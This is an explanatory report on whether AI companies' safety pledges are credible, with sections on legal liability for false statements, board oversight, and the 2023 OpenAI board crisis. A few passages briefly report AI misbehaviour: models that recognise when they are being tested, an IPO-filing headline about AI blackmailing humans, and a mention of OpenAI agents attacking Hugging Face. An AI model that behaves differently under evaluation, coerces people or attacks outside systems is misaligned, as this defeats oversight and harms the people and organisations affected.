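In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google published principles for AI. It said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms.

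Google seems to have made a financial sacrifice to keep this promise. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, and Amazon was the favorite to win. The sacrifice was therefore probably much smaller than $10 billion, but Google gave up a chance at the contract while its competitors kept bidding.

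Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law, but they don't name any kind of weapon that Google won't help build.

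Google also revised this pledge openly, although Hassabis and Manyika did not dwell on what it had removed. Anthropic argued that keeping its promise alone might not make anyone safer, whereas Google's leaders came closer to saying that the promise itself no longer suited the circumstances, because helping a democracy's armed forces could be good. Someone could sincerely have made the promise in 2018 and rejected it in 2025. But Google stood to win more military business by 2025, so the change is also compatible with a purely commercial motive.

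### The frameworks promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the more modest promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They would use these frameworks to show how they were managing the dangers of their most capable models. The group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, along with companies from South Korea, China, France and the United Arab Emirates.

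Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published such documents when they signed, so for them this part of the promise required almost nothing. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. xAI released a draft by the deadline but did not finish it until August 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar frameworks. That count may include companies that did not sign at Seoul, so it doesn't measure how many kept the promise.

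The signatories' promise to publish was easier to keep than their promise to limit risk. They agreed to define how much risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't stay below that level. Outsiders can't verify that a company has kept this promise without seeing what it knew about its model when it decided to go ahead. Each company also sets its own limit, so it could keep the promise by setting the limit high.

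Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and its 2026 statement that it can't commit unilaterally to its own recommendations is in tension with them. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, so it mainly commits them to being open about their reasons. Anthropic did explain its change publicly.

### A promise kept under pressure

The same week Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it kept another promise at considerable cost. Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported that the policy change came during a fight with the Pentagon over the company's "red lines". Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human control. These limits on a customer also amounted to a public promise about what Anthropic would allow.

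The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic a deadline to agree. Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court. NYU Stern's *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), written about a week before the dispute came to a head, called it a defining test of whether companies can deploy AI responsibly while armed forces compete for it.

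Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon what it wanted is better evidence of the company's priorities than the money it lost by holding back Claude in 2022, because this time its leaders knew the likely penalty before they chose. The refusal may have won some admirers among customers and engineers, which would partly offset the penalty. Still, a leader who cared only about revenue would probably have agreed.

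### What the different outcomes reveal about honesty

| Pledge | Classification |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI: 20% of computing power for superalignment** | Probably broken as a promise to the team, impossible to verify as a promise to all safety work |
| **Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards for dangerous models** | Kept, at a moderate cost |
| **Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards** | Openly revised in 2026 |
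| **Anthropic: limits on military use** | Kept at a visible cost in February 2026 |
| **Google: no AI for weapons** | Kept at some cost in 2018, openly revised in 2025 |
| **Seoul: publish a safety framework** | Kept by the leading American companies, late in xAI's case |
| **Seoul: stop if the risk is intolerable** | Impossible to verify |

To see why these outcomes differ as evidence, suppose a regulator is judging whether an executive meant a promise that has become expensive to keep. He thinks it equally likely that she meant it when she made it and that she said it only because it sounded good. The next table gives his guesses, as percentages, about how each kind of executive would behave.

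| What she does | If she meant it | If she didn't | Chance that she meant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the promise** | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| **Revises it openly** | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| **Breaks it quietly** | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| **Leaves no way to tell** | 30% | 35% | 46% |

An executive's open revision of a promise is weak evidence that she originally meant it, because an executive who never meant it would often find it easier to break it quietly and avoid criticism. But the regulator should be less confident in her next promise, because he has learned that she will change her commitments when they become inconvenient.

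If a dangerous model reaches the public, the people it harms are no better off because the company revised its promise instead of breaking it. The distinction matters much more for judging whether to trust the executive's word than for deciding whether her company needs rules.

A regulator learns almost nothing from a promise that no one can verify, and should be more suspicious if the executive could easily have made it verifiable but chose not to. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months on what they did to meet each commitment, and they praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its promises alongside its actions. Outsiders can test the specific claims on such a page, though it is only the company's own account.

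Whether a promise is kept also depends on who made it and what it was about. Within a few days, Anthropic revised its pledge about a pause and kept its military limits at its own expense, so its record doesn't fit a general claim that it keeps or breaks its promises. One possible reason is that Anthropic could enforce the military limits alone by refusing a customer, but had come to think a pause would work only if competitors joined.

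### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Greg Brockman, not Sam Altman, signed for OpenAI.

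The Accord is one page long. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and that stop the models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
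3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. They wrote that governments might eventually turn these steps into law, and that they were committed to the steps either way.

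Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), but it created no new regulatory requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as voluntary in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose an auditor it likes and agree with that auditor on what to test.

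The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one way, by specifying who will check on companies and whom they will tell. The earlier commitments mostly covered what companies would do. But the Accord repeats two of the faults that Wang and colleagues found. Its terms are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for companies that mainly build models, and none of its four layers includes a deadline or a duty to publish what the auditor finds. By the tests of a credible commitment, an outsider could notice if a company had no auditor but would struggle to notice if its auditor was weak.

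These gaps make it hard to judge compliance by December. The evaluation group METR had reviewed Anthropic by the end of November, which looks like an example of the third layer. However, 17 days before he signed the Accord, Amodei had promised to bring in outside evaluators, so Anthropic might well have arranged such a review without it. The published estimate from METR's review also concerned how fast Anthropic was improving its models, not whether its controls worked. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the beginning of February 2027, but its assignment, as Crowell & Moring describe it, doesn't include checking on the six companies.

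The board committee will probably be the easiest part to check. Publicly traded companies tell their shareholders which committees their boards have and who sits on them, and OpenAI is the only one of the companies behind the six signatures that isn't publicly traded. Shareholders will be able to see whether the committee exists and whether its members look independent, but not what the auditor told it.

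## Legal penalties for false statements

The White House Accord carries no legal penalty, but an executive who makes false statements about her company's safety work may still break the law. If a false statement can lead to a lawsuit, a fine or prison, someone who doesn't believe it has a reason not to make it. American law is strictest about specific factual claims that a company makes to its investors. It does little about vague reassurance, and it often requires proof of what the speaker knew or believed.

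### Fraud on investors

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 is the main American rule against lying to investors. It bars "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling a security. It also bars half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because the speaker left out something important. The rule covers shares in private companies such as OpenAI and applies to speeches and social media posts as well as formal reports.

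Suppose a chief executive tells investors that her new model passed every hacking test, when in fact it failed one. Investors who sue her must prove four main things:

1. The statement was false or misleading about something *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important.
2. She intended to deceive them or was reckless, for example by ignoring an obvious danger that the statement was wrong.
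3. They relied on the statement. If the shares trade in an efficient market, courts usually presume this, because the price reflects what the company has said publicly.
4. The falsehood caused them to lose money.

The SEC can also sue her, and it doesn't have to prove reliance or loss.

Silence alone doesn't violate this part of the rule, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 in *Macquarie v. Moab*. If the executive never mentions testing, investors can't sue her under this provision over the failed test, even if they would have wanted to know about it. She can therefore comply with the provision without being candid. But if she says the model "did well in our safety tests" and omits the failure, investors may have a case.

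A promise can be fraudulent too, if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2001, the Hong Kong company Wharf had sold an American company an option to buy shares in its cable television business while secretly planning never to honor it. Wharf's internal documents helped prove its intention. An executive who sincerely promises to pause development and later changes her mind hasn't committed this kind of fraud.

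### Praise, opinions and forecasts

Courts call vague corporate praise *puffery* and assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna, which had stressed the importance of obeying the law before regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business. The court thought the statements were too generic to mislead anyone. An executive can therefore reduce her legal risk by replacing an exact claim about her company's tests with a less useful sentence about how much she values safety.

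Opinions are harder to classify. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors when it offered shares that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion isn't unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong. But a speaker who gives an opinion she doesn't hold makes a false statement about what she believes. She can also mislead investors with a sincere opinion if she leaves out facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

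An executive who says "We believe our model is safe" suggests that someone has tested the model. If nobody has, the statement can mislead investors even if the executive believes it.

A 1995 law gives forecasts extra protection, known as the *safe harbor*. Investors generally can't sue over a forecast if the company labeled it as one and attached meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

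| What she tells investors | Type of statement | What could make it fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| **"The model passed all 12 hacking tests."** | Fact | It failed one, and she knew this or was reckless |
| **"Safety is at the heart of everything we do."** | Puffery | Usually nothing |
| **"I believe the model is safe."** | Opinion | She doesn't believe it, or she knows that nobody has tested it |
| **"Our next model will be safer."** | Forecast | She knew it wouldn't be, and attached no meaningful warning |
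| **"We won't sell it until outsiders have tested it."** | Promise | She already planned to sell it untested |

The safe harbor doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. The usual justification is that investors have little past reporting to judge the company's forecasts against, while its owners have much to gain from optimism. Courts may still excuse a forecast in an offering if it came with specific warnings.

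The law is also stricter about offering documents. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can recover losses from a company whose offering document contained a material falsehood, without proving intent to deceive. Directors and the executives who sign the document can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't. A chief executive who sincerely repeated an error from a misread spreadsheet would probably not be liable under Rule 10b-5, but her company could be liable under Section 11 if the error appeared in the offering document.

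The possible penalty also grows with the size of the offering, because buyers can claim up to what they paid. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### What Anthropic told investors about AI risk

OpenAI has given outsiders nothing comparable to examine. It confidentially submitted a draft offering document to the SEC in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

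Anthropic made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on 26 October. The cover says that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy. Investors' main protection is the threat of later penalties for false statements.

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. The company also warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place.

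These warnings are weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than the legal penalties might suggest. A company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed, so its lawyers have a reason to include every risk they can think of. Anthropic had a further reason to include the warning about human extinction, because investors could have quoted Amodei against a filing that left it out. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Suppose 99% of leaders with his public record would include the warning if they still believed it, and 95% would if they no longer did. Reading the warning would then raise a regulator's estimate that such a leader believes it from 50% to only 51%.

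Anthropic's IPO filing reports that people have raised concerns about existential risk "both within our organization" and outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. That statement would be true even if none of the company's directors shared the concern, so it doesn't commit them to an opinion that a court could test under *Omnicare*.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was much blunter after Jacob Coxon resigned. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the decade, according to The State of AI, a little-known news site. "Could" is accurate whether the chance is 1% or 25%. Investors would struggle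 to claim that this misled them, though, because Amodei's estimate was already public.

More specific admissions are more informative. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic said its models may recognize when they are being tested and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). A company without this problem would have little reason to say so. In the same draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for its spending on it.

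Share-offering rules can also lead a company to disclose facts it would prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic's October filing didn't include full third-quarter results, and some people accused it of hiding them. thezvi thought it hadn't had time to prepare them. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that an amendment on 2 November disclosed an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after a $974 million profit in the previous one.

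All these rules protect investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing covers harm to other people only where it might cost Anthropic money. He wants the company to publish a second document about risks to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti says its disclosures so far describe effort more than results.

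On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). An investor would find it hard to sue over this because the promise leaves Anthropic to decide how much confidence is enough.

### Musk's "funding secured" post

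On 7 August 2018, Musk wrote on Twitter, "Am considering taking Tesla private at $420. Funding secured." Tesla's shares rose about 11% that day. He abandoned the plan 17 days later.

The SEC sued Musk for fraud that September, alleging that he had never discussed the price or other essential terms with any source of funding. Musk said that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had assured him of its support at a meeting a week before the post. He later testified that he could also have paid for the deal by selling some of his SpaceX shares.

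Musk settled within days, without admitting or denying the allegations. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he stepped down as Tesla's chairman for at least three years but stayed chief executive. Tesla also had to supervise what he wrote about the company. Musk has since said he settled only because banks would otherwise have cut off Tesla's credit.

Investors who had lost money sued separately. In 2022 Judge Edward Chen ruled that the post was false and that Musk had been reckless in writing it. At trial the next year, jurors had to accept both findings and decide whether the falsehood was material and had caused the investors' losses. They found for Musk in less than two hours.

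| | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| **SEC settlement, 2018** | Musk and Tesla accepted penalties | Whether the SEC's allegations were true |
| **Judge's ruling, 2022** | The post was false, and Musk was at least reckless | Whether he believed it, and whether it harmed investors |
| **Jury verdict, 2023** | The investors hadn't proved their claim | Which part of the claim had failed |

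The verdict doesn't show that the funding was secure. Nor does the settlement show that Musk lied, because a person can make a reckless statement and still believe it. For example, someone might leave a friendly meeting convinced that he has a deal without checking whether he does.

The settlement is also weak evidence of how well fines deter very rich executives. Musk was worth about $20 billion at the time, so his share of the fine was about 0.1% of his fortune. He later wrote that the post was "Worth it". Losing the chairmanship may have mattered more to him.

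### Lying to Congress

An executive who knowingly and willfully tells a material lie in a congressional investigation or review can go to prison for up to five years, even if she isn't under oath. If she is, she can also face a perjury charge with the same maximum sentence. The main federal perjury law applies to a witness who states something "which he does not believe to be true", so a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the witness didn't believe the statement.

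Perjury doesn't cover misleading answers that are literally true. In a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had had one too. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1973 because his answer was true, and held that it was the lawyer's job to ask a clearer question.

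Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI raises a similar problem, because he later acknowledged an indirect stake through Y Combinator. If he understood "equity" to mean shares he held himself, he believed his answer. A senator could have avoided the ambiguity by asking whether he had any direct or indirect financial interest in OpenAI.

Even a clear denial can be hard to prosecute. In 2012 a jury acquitted the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens of lying to Congress about using performance-enhancing drugs. The law is still useful for deterring false claims about the past, such as whether a company ran a test, but much less useful when an executive predicts that a new rule would be disastrous.

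### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It expects a company to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it.

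In 2025, the FTC accused a company called Workado of advertising its detector of AI-generated writing as 98% accurate, when independent testing had put its accuracy at 53%. Workado settled and agreed not to make accuracy claims without evidence. The FTC didn't need to know what Workado's managers privately believed about the tool.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking an order or a specific rule. Its legal authority is also clearer over advertising than over an executive's essay about public policy.

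On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. An inquiry is not an accusation of deception, but the FTC can demand internal documents, which may be more useful than a fine for finding out whether public claims match private ones.

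### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It prohibits a developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. *Catastrophic risk* here means a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

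Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and may not mislead people about whether they are following it.

SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If a chief executive sincerely says a model is safe without asking for the test results, her company may not meet the second condition. The exception would probably protect the company if she had relied on a careful report that later proved wrong.

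The rule also covers exaggerated dangers. If AI companies invented dangers to impress investors, as some skeptics suspect, they could break the same law as a company that hid real ones.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties. They apply only to the larger developers and reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A fine of that size would do little to deter a company with a valuable model to sell, although the publicity from a penalty might.

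In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Because the law is new, courts have had little chance to decide what counts as reasonable.

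New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents it required, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version that was closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The higher limit for repeated violations makes it slightly harder for developers to treat the penalty as a routine expense.

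### Proving what someone believed

Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 need evidence of an executive's state of mind early in the case. A judge will dismiss their complaint unless the facts in it make deceit or recklessness at least as plausible as an innocent explanation. They usually have to meet this test before they can demand the company's internal documents, where the best evidence is likely to be, so they often depend on former employees, leaks or a government investigation instead.

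Executives know these documents can be used against them, so they may stop writing down their doubts. Discussing a failed test only in meetings makes a company harder to sue, but also harder to run safely.

Laws that require statements to have a factual basis avoid part of this problem. Test records can show whether a company had evidence for a claim at the time, even if nobody can establish what the chief executive thought. However, these laws can penalize people who were honest but careless, which is easier to justify for a fine than for a prison sentence.

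### When liability makes executives say less

Penalties can also silence people who would have told the truth. Suppose that, without a penalty, an executive's claim that her model is safe is as uninformative as the general warning in the earlier example. The next table shows what a regulator who starts at 50% should conclude if a penalty makes both executives who believe the claim and those who don't less likely to make it.

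| | Believers who say it | Non-believers who say it | Belief, if she says it | Belief, if she is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| **Moderate penalty** | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| **Severe or unclear penalty** | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |

The moderate penalty makes the statement much more informative. Under the severe penalty, the few executives who speak are still fairly credible, but more than nine in ten say nothing, and the regulator can learn almost nothing from their silence.

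Liability can discourage warnings too. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Someone injured by an AI system could cite Amodei's essays as proof that the company knew of the danger. If he begins to warn less often now that Anthropic is a public company, he may have become less worried, or he may just be following his lawyers' advice.

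## How boards are meant to restrain a chief executive

Courts and regulators usually act after an executive has misled someone, but a company's board can act while the executive is still in charge, and can dismiss her. Directors get much of their information from the executive they supervise, though, so one who misleads them also weakens their ability to stop her. Staff opposition can also limit a board's power. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave.

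### Separating decisions from their approval

A chief executive who releases an AI model too early may collect a bonus for it. If the model fails, shareholders lose money, and if it is dangerous, strangers may get hurt. Economists call this an *agency problem*. The person who makes a decision doesn't bear most of its consequences, so her interests differ from those of the people who do.

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how organizations with this problem survive. They divided a decision into four steps. For the release of a new model, the steps might look like this:

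1. **Initiation.** The chief executive proposes to release the model.
2. **Ratification.** The board approves or rejects the proposal.
3. **Implementation.** Her staff release the model.
4. **Monitoring.** The board checks how the release went, and rewards or penalizes the people responsible.

Fama and Jensen call initiating and implementing decisions *decision management*, and ratifying and monitoring them *decision control*. They argue that when managers don't bear the main consequences of their decisions, an organization has to give these two roles to different people. A shopkeeper can do all four steps herself because she bears the losses from her own mistakes.

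Large listed companies also have two outside checks. Their share price falls when investors think managers are doing badly, and a bidder can then buy the company and replace its managers. Nonprofits have neither check, so they depend more on their boards. Fama and Jensen expected even small nonprofits to separate control from management.

Their theory is mainly about protecting people whose money is at risk. Most of the people an AI model might injure own no shares in the company and can't vote for its directors. An ordinary board has a financial reason to protect them only as far as harming them would cost the company money.

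### The board's tools

A board has five main ways to restrain a chief executive, and she can weaken each of them by controlling what the directors know.

| Tool | How the board uses it | How a chief executive can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hiring and firing** | Replaces her if it loses confidence in her | She hides the reasons it might have for doing so |
| **Pay** | Rewards the results it wants | She reports the results that determine her pay |
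| **Approval rights** | Refuses a release, a merger or a large contract | She describes the proposal misleadingly, or says it doesn't need approval |
| **Committees** | Asks a few directors to study safety or the accounts closely | She chooses which staff brief them |
| **Investigations** | Hires outside lawyers to read documents and interview staff | She gives it no reason to suspect anything |

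Boards find it particularly hard to use pay to encourage safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, considers giving employees and executives more shares if their company avoids AI accidents. But someone has to measure safety, and whoever does gains a lot of influence over pay. The danger may also appear long after the usual three-year period for such awards, and few recruits would accept shares they couldn't have for a decade. Pay gave OpenAI's board even less influence over Altman, who drew a modest salary and said he held no shares in the company.

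Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, want the law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. The White House Accord asks its signatories for something similar. A committee gives directors time to ask better questions, but they still need honest answers.

### The legal duty to oversee

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight through several cases. Under that duty, directors can't just wait for bad news to reach them.

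The health care company Caremark pleaded guilty to fraud in a case about payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and the episode cost it about $250 million. Shareholders accused the directors of failing to notice. In 1996 a Delaware judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings it important information. Lawyers call claims that directors failed in this duty *Caremark claims*.

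*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and managers hadn't passed several warnings on to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort to monitor it. A court might well say the same about the safety of an AI company's models.

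In January 2023 a judge ruled that officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day, have this duty too. Shareholders had accused McDonald's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upward. By that reasoning, a head of safety who knowingly hid a dangerous test result from the board could be breaking the law. So could a chief executive who did the same, since a chief executive's area is the whole company.

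Shareholders rarely win such cases. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just that they did the job badly. This usually means showing that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or knew of serious warnings and deliberately did nothing. Shareholders also sue on the company's behalf, so they normally have to show that its directors couldn't fairly decide whether the company should sue. The McDonald's case failed partly for this reason within weeks of the ruling on officers. A few claims do survive and settle, such as the one against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, which settled for $237.5 million in 2021.

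The Blue Bell shareholder could use the board's records to argue that the board hadn't monitored food safety. But if an AI company's chief executive falsifies the safety report that directors hear every month, the minutes will still show that they had a reporting system, and the directors can truthfully say that nobody warned them. The duty gives directors a strong reason to ask about safety but a much weaker reason to check what they are told.

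These suits also require shareholders, and OpenAI's top-level organization in 2023 was a nonprofit that had none. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties.

### How directors depend on candor

Outside directors usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year. The chief executive decides much of what they discuss and often presents it herself. They can't verify everything she tells them without doing her job as well as their own.

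Directors can check some of what a chief executive tells them. Suppose they independently verify one in five of her statements, chosen at random, and she misstates four things in a year. The chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. After catching one, they can start checking much more. But this works only for statements she has made, so it won't reveal a product launch she never mentions.

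Fama and Jensen expected boards to restrain a chief executive by hearing from several managers. People who work together learn things about one another that nobody above them can easily see. The boards of large companies should therefore include several top managers and ask more junior ones about their bosses. Boards should also protect these managers from colleagues who might fire them in revenge.

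OpenAI's board fitted this description well in some ways. Three of its six directors in November 2023 worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Much of the case against Altman reached the outside directors through Sutskever's memo. But the system worked slowly, because Sutskever had considered acting for at least a year before he sent the memo.

Helen Toner testified at the 2026 trial that she wasn't surprised to learn of ChatGPT from Twitter because "I was used to the board not being very informed" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Tasha McCauley said in her deposition that "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman (Courthouse News). A director could easily dismiss each of these interactions as too minor to raise.

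When the board dismissed Altman, it said his lack of candor was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". People still dispute whether the charge was fair, but it is a coherent reason to dismiss a chief executive, even if his decisions have done no harm. If an executive tells the board that a product has passed a review it never had, the directors lose their chance to judge the product, even if the product is safe. They also have to wonder which other approvals they gave on false information.

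### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It later needed far more money than donors would give, so it created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell shares to investors and give them to employees. Until a reorganization in 2025, the nonprofit's board controlled all of these subsidiaries.

This structure was meant to stop investors from putting profit ahead of the mission. They could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI advised them to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also promised that licenses to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Fortune (2023) described the directors' job as preventing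 "an AI apocalypse" rather than protecting shareholders.

On paper, the board was unusually strong. Directors chose their own successors, and no investor could remove them. A majority could dismiss the chief executive or another director in writing, without a formal meeting or warning.

The board was also small. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and the remaining six hadn't replaced them. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for Altman's removal, so the four votes needed for a majority had to come from Sutskever and all three outside directors: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

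### The events of 17–22 November

All four signed. The table follows what happened next.

| Date in 2023 | Events |
|---|---|
| **Thursday 16 November** | The four directors sign a document that dismisses Altman and makes Murati interim chief executive, according to The Verge (2026). |
| **Friday 17 November** | They tell Altman on a video call and announce the decision soon afterward. Brockman loses his position as chairman and resigns from the company. Three senior researchers follow him. |
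| **Saturday 18 November** | The directors discuss bringing Altman back. They reportedly agree in principle to resign but miss the deadline for doing so. |
| **Sunday 19 November** | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's office, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The board instead appoints Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. |
| **Monday 20 November** | Microsoft says that it will hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. OpenAI employees threaten to join them unless the directors resign and both men return. In the end, 745 of 770 sign the letter. |
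| **Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November** | The two sides agree that Altman will return as chief executive. |

The board's announcement gave no example of what Altman had done. Altman testified in 2026 that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the directors had told him only that he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). The former directors gave a fuller reason at the same trial, citing a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

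Altman made some concessions to return. He and Brockman stayed off the board, and he agreed to the investigation that WilmerHale later carried out. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo remained a director, and Bret Taylor joined as chairman and Larry Summers as the third member. Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

### Why the removal failed

One explanation is that the directors prepared badly and explained their decision even worse. They gave Microsoft almost no notice, and Shear, whom they had chosen, said he would open an investigation into the dismissal. Altman had gathered experienced advisers at his house, and The New Yorker reported that one of them sent a journalist negative information about the board. Charan, in *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*, blames a failure "of governance, of imagination, of humility". INSEAD Knowledge puts more of the blame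 on the founders, who had built a poor board and then served on it while divided among themselves.

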